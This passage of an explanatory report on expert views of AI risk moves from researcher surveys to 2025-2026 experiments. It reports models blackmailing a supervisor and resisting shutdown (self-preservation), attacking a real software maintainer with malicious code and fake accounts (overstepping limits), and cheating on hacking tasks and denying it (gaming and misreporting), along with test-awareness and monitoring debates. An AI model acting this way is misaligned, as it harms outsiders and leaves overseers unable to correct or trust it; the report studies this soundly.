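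To avoid the problem of specialist conferences, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, working with Dafoe and others, wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 (22 per cent) replied, and the team published the main results in 2017. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), each person answered a random subset of the questions. This allowed the team to find that small changes in wording altered the answers.

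The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by about 2062. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date moved to about 2139. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should have been no later than the first, yet it was 77 years later. The survey's dates therefore depend partly on how the question was worded.

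Grace and her colleagues also showed researchers a version of Russell's argument that a capable machine may push variables its objective leaves out to extreme values. Of those who answered, 70 per cent thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and 5 per cent ranked the problem among the most important in the field. But 63 per cent thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on the field's other problems. Half gave the intelligence explosion argument at most a 40 per cent chance of being broadly correct.

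Andrew Ng was close to the majority view on urgency when he compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars. His hope that people could lay the argument to rest was further from that view, since 47 per cent of the researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had, and only 11 per cent wanted it to have less.

The median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent. This is not directly comparable with the 8 per cent that Müller and Bostrom's cited authors gave, because their figure was a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, 1,321 estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5 per cent and their mean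 as 16.2 per cent. Nine invented answers of 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 30 and 90 per cent would have the same median and almost the same mean. A journalist could honestly report either that the typical researcher sees a risk of one in 20 or that researchers on average see a risk of one in six.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers in the 2023 survey, depending on the version of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Serious concern was therefore far from an extreme minority view by then, and it may never have been one.

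Hinton and Bengio became much more alarmed in 2023, but the typical researcher apparently did not. The median survey answer was 5 per cent in both 2016 and 2023, even though the later question also covered permanent loss of power, which should have raised the answers.

Researchers got a very different result when they put a slightly altered version of the question to the audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard. The mean answer before the event began was 50.5 per cent. The new wording and two more years of progress in AI may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend such an event are also likely to be worried already.

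### Are sceptics unfamiliar with the argument?

Alexander suspected in 2015 that many researchers with opinions about the risk didn't know the arguments for it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by surveying 111 people, most of them academics who had published at a major machine-learning conference. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) He asked whether they agreed with statements that closely match the claims of the main figures in the earlier dispute.

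| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| People can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

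The answers on goals and off switches tended to go together. Field identified one cluster of people who saw AI as a controllable tool and another who saw it as an uncontrollable agent, which resembles the old disagreement between Hawkins and Omohundro. The last two rows also show how much wording matters. Their shares add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have thought both that the risks were overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

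Field's survey data only weakly support his suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" fairly well or better, and people who knew it were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Half of the respondents expected drives toward self-preservation, so many evidently knew the idea without knowing the term. Field also had participants read a short passage, in some cases Russell's summary of the danger, and their opinions barely changed. A short passage is a weak test, but it should have had some effect if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism.

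Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 per cent replied. With a rate that low, a modest difference in willingness to reply can distort the result. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 researchers are worried, and 20 per cent of them reply but only 7.5 per cent of the others do. The survey would then have 40 worried respondents and 60 others, making the worried share 40 per cent, twice the true figure. The bias could equally run the other way if worried researchers were tired of such surveys.

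### Did a researcher's approach to intelligence matter?

None of these surveys separates cortical theorists from other researchers, so they can't show whether Hawkins or Poggio was typical of people who study the cortex. Müller and Bostrom came closest by asking which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and respondents could choose several. Integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience were each chosen by 42 per cent, and artificial neural networks by 40 per cent. These options match the three groups this report covers well, and Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and their forecasts.

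This is some evidence that a person's theory of intelligence had less influence on their forecasts than the essays and interviews suggest. But respondents who ticked "computational neuroscience" had not necessarily spent ten years on a theory of the neocortex, as Hawkins had. Some respondents also ticked several boxes, which makes the groups harder to compare, and a survey of 170 people could detect only a fairly large difference.

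An earlier poll shows how unusual Hawkins's optimism about brain science was. In 2006, 110 people at a Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years of AI research estimated when scientists would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. Twelve said within ten years, while 59 said it would take more than 50 years or never happen.

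## What later AI systems show about the objections

By 2025 and 2026, companies had built AI systems capable enough to provide evidence about some of the claims researchers had made a decade earlier. Nearly all of that evidence comes from large language models and from agents, programs that use such a model to carry out long tasks. It bears directly on what LeCun and Ng said about machines in general, but less directly on Hawkins's artificial neocortex and Loosemore's swarm, because nobody has built either.

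### Was human-level AI too distant to study?

Legg had forecast the late 2020s and Hinton 2070 or later, while Ng guessed that evil AI might be hundreds of years away. Most of these dates are still in the future. When Etzioni polled eminent researchers in 2016, over 90 per cent said superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never arrive. Their prediction cannot be confirmed until 2041, although superintelligence could arrive sooner and prove it wrong.

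Still, people who think AI has a very long way to go usually expect slow progress, and progress in mathematics and software has been fast. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures tasks by how long they take a person and tracks a system's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had grown about sixfold in nine months, doubling every three and a half months. METR also warned that many readers overstate the measure's precision. A time horizon of eight hours does not mean that a system can work alone for eight hours.

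Some of the weaknesses that sceptics pointed to remain. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher who helped to develop the proof checker Lean, grants that language models need an extraordinary amount of data and learn only superficially after training. The researcher had expected such flaws to keep the technology within safe limits, but now thinks they barely reduce the danger, because a system that learns inefficiently can still keep getting better at steering events. Ng's argument from translation systems also failed to address this possibility.

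Ng also said he did not know how to work on the problem productively, which was reasonable in 2015. Ten years later, researchers could run experiments on deception, resistance to shutdown and disregard for instructions in models that still fell short of human-level AI. Even if AGI turns out to be decades away, the objection was a poor guide to when useful work could begin.

### Do machines protect themselves if nobody builds in a drive?

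In June 2025 Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a test of 16 models from several companies. Nobody had told the models to value their own survival. In the best-known scenario, which Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a model reads a fictional company's emails, which reveal that a supervisor plans to shut it down at five o'clock and is having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in up to 96 per cent of runs. In a more extreme scenario, an executive planned to replace the models, and most of them cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die.

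The obvious criticism is that the story was contrived. The emails supplied a threat, a secret and a deadline, so a model trained on fiction might have been continuing a thriller plot. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, object that the test forced a choice on the models. Anthropic had examined part of this criticism by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the supervisor in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it decided the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of the runs in which it decided it was not. This difference is awkward for the critics, because a model that was only playing a part should not have behaved worse when it took the events to be real.

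In another experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

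Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that this shows much about catastrophe, because the models had been told to finish a task and nothing suggested that finishing it would hurt anyone. Researchers at DeepMind later found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the models were told that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and install a more capable replacement. A machine trying to survive should have resisted harder then, so confusion about which instruction took priority explains the result better.

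In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to remove both the drama and the confusion. They gave ten models seven ordinary office jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one job, the agent has to save a training run that cost controls are about to cancel. It can export the work and ask for an extension, or it can disable the controls. The team tested each model on each job under eight conditions, three times per condition, for 1,680 runs in all.

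The models took an instrumentally useful shortcut of this kind in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, a rate of about 17 per cent, while the other eight models averaged about 2 per cent. Telling a model that success was critical made little difference, but blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. This pattern looks more like Bostrom's account than like an instinct, because the models broke the rules mostly when the task could not succeed otherwise. However, the behaviour was uncommon, and some of the shortcuts had nothing to do with survival.

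Training can change such behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to remove it. The company settled on training examples in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight. According to the company's own summary, *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. That is a striking improvement, although models can easily recognise a test this well known.

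In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report four further failures from experiments in which leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. According to *OpenAI曝出内部测试异常* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 环球网, an OpenAI model working as a research assistant inside the company planned to restart itself after learning that it would be shut down. This did not happen in a scenario written to provoke blackmail, but the article describes only a plan, which is weaker evidence than an attempt.

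Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of loss of control, covering systems available up to mid-2025. They judged the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. They gave no study a high mark for how well its findings would apply to real use.

Taken literally, the claim that Hawkins and LeCun made is false, because models have protected themselves although no engineer set out to make them do so. Hawkins could answer that the drive comes from training on human writing, which is full of people and fictional machines that fight for their lives. That would save the claim but make it much less reassuring, because engineers could then install a motive without intending to or noticing. LeCun's related belief, that engineers can shape a machine's motives, has held up better.

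The tests don't establish that most capable machines will resist shutdown. Thorstad points out that a machine may have many goals, and that some of them, such as respecting what people want, count against protecting itself. Surviving may help the machine achieve one goal but not its goals as a whole, and a catastrophe would defeat many goals. Bostrom's argument therefore needs a further premise about how heavily the machine weighs its different goals.

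### Does a capable machine act on what people meant?

Loosemore argued that a very intelligent machine would notice when its plan was not what people had intended and act on that knowledge. An accident in July 2026 gave researchers a way to test this. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Mythos 5. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, though nobody came to harm.

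During the run, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character, and UK AISI investigated whether this was an honest mistake. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the inquiry, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

1. They condensed the record of the run, up to the moment before the attack, into a summary of the kind that agents use to keep track of long tasks.
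2. They added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.
3. They let the model continue in a simulation, where it could not hurt anyone.
4. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of bounds, but with all 16 additions it still attacked in every run. It generally stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The size of this gap between words and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they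 found a clear gap in just three models.

Rob Bensinger's 2013 slogan, "the genie knows, but doesn't care", fits only part of this. Mythos 5 often failed to consider harm at all, and when it did, it tended to find bad reasons for thinking that the target was not real, rather than accept that it was hurting someone and carry on. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have one too. The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training which rewards finished tasks caused it, though they had no access to the training itself.

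Mythos 5 gave one judgement when answering a question and acted on a different one when completing a task. Neither side of the earlier argument had predicted quite this. Loosemore thought that a highly intelligent mind could not tolerate a contradiction between what it knew and what it did, while his critics imagined a machine with accurate beliefs and the wrong goal.

The investigators then gave eight models 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver an attack on an outsider.

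| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
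| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it ran into difficulties, so this is weak evidence that it respected people's wishes. OpenAI's later and more capable models had higher attack rates, a trend that UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported. If intelligence brought respect for what people meant, the rates should have fallen. However, in 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's output described the results it was receiving as fabricated, so the model may behave differently in surroundings it treats as real.

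Anthropic's later models look much more like the machine Loosemore expected. They understood that an attack was wrong and usually gave that as their reason for stopping. But they also suspected that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

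Other evidence favours Loosemore more clearly. All the models in the replay of the incident could describe the attack as harmful to someone, so they had a far better grasp of human concerns than Yudkowsky's hypothetical network trained on smiles. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants and found no confirmed cases. After discovering that Claude models had broken into real systems during other exercises, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four such incidents and nothing else as severe. The search relied on automated screening, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

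Minor disregard for people's intentions is much more common. AISI had also monitored five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Loosemore was therefore right that capable machines would understand what people meant, but wrong to expect that understanding to govern what they did. Later evidence better supports his interest in checking with people. An explicit prohibition, which helps only if somebody foresees the act, stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 runs, whereas 16 facts about the victim had stopped it in none.

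### Why the failures did little harm

Anthropic's published case that its models are safe relies partly on the models' limited abilities. Its *Risk Report* (2026) begins the argument about misalignment with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

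In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards or training in good values. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but required no redactions.

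LeCun and Ng could claim some support from this, since they had always said that existing systems were too weak to threaten humanity. But that weakness protects people only until the systems improve, and the METR reviewers did not find that other protections were ready to replace it.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", are more hopeful. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they think known containment methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They also see a benefit in the agents misbehaving publicly while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, because this gave companies and governments a warning. This supports LeCun and Poggio, who expected gradual progress to give people time. But if later models learn to recognise tests, a fall in detected incidents could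 mean either that training works or that failures are going undetected.

Kapoor and Narayanan also admit two mistakes. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they underestimated how fast ability could improve in particular fields such as hacking. Hawkins relied on the same assumption about precautions when he said that engineers could build bad cars but don't. The second mistake is relevant to his argument about the speed of learning.

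### Does learning have to wait for the physical world?

Hawkins said that no machine could become superintelligent overnight, because learning takes time and much of it has to happen in the world. How far this holds depends heavily on the subject. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check many proofs in seconds, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts a day. In software, tests often run in minutes. AI has advanced fastest in these two subjects.

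Progress in laboratory science depends on how long experiments take. If a new drug needs six years of trials, a machine that thinks 100 times as fast as people still has to wait six years for the results.

Machines can also learn from experiments that people have already done. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, trained within weeks on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had spent some fifty years working out. Hawkins was right that somebody had to do that slow work, but he gave too little weight to the possibility that people had already done much of it and published the results.

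Driving is a good test of his view because a car has to deal with weather, roads and other drivers. Waymo spent more than a decade developing cars that could drive themselves before it opened its driverless taxi service to the public, and it began in a sunny suburb with new roads laid out on a grid (Skorburg, 2026, *Will AI Harm Us?*). By June 2026 its cars had covered over 270 million miles without a driver, about 20,000 years of driving for a typical American. They had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. The system took far longer to learn than a teenager, who needs months. But Waymo can give every car what the whole fleet has learned, while each person has to learn to drive individually.

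Hawkins's argument has held up for robots and laboratories, but it is weak reassurance about an intelligence explosion, because improving AI consists largely of mathematics and software. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from machines doing AI research was low for models of July 2026, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for such research. Physical limits still slow AI research, since training a large model takes weeks or months and somebody has to manufacture the chips. These limits make it slower than mathematics, but probably still much faster than medicine. Hacking also takes place almost entirely in software, so a machine could become dangerous as a hacker long before it could run a laboratory or a factory.

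### Does real intelligence need the brain's design?

Hawkins believed that researchers would have to understand the neocortex before they could build truly intelligent machines. Deep-learning researchers went ahead without that understanding. Their networks borrow a few ideas from biology, but no known part of the brain learns by training on trillions of words. The systems that prove theorems and write software all come from deep learning.

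Models of the cortex have advanced much less. The Thousand Brains Project, the successor to HTM, released software called Monty in 2024. Monty learns the shapes of household objects from a few examples by moving a sensor over them, but it does not write programs or hold conversations. By then, Numenta had started selling software that runs large language models more cheaply on ordinary processors.

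Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on deep learning and very little on cortical models, so the results can't show which design would do better with equal support. Hawkins can also point out that brains still learn from far less data. A 20-year-old has heard and read perhaps 200 million words, while Meta trained Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024, on more than 10 trillion, at least 50,000 times as many. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, notes that if intelligence means turning experience into competence efficiently, language models lag very far behind people.

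On that definition, Hawkins may still be right that nobody has built real intelligence, but that did not protect the maintainer whom Mythos 5 attacked. Machines did not need a copy of the cortex to gain the abilities that make them dangerous, such as finding weaknesses in software and persuading people. If researchers discover how brains learn so much from so little, they will be able to add that ability to the ones machines already have.
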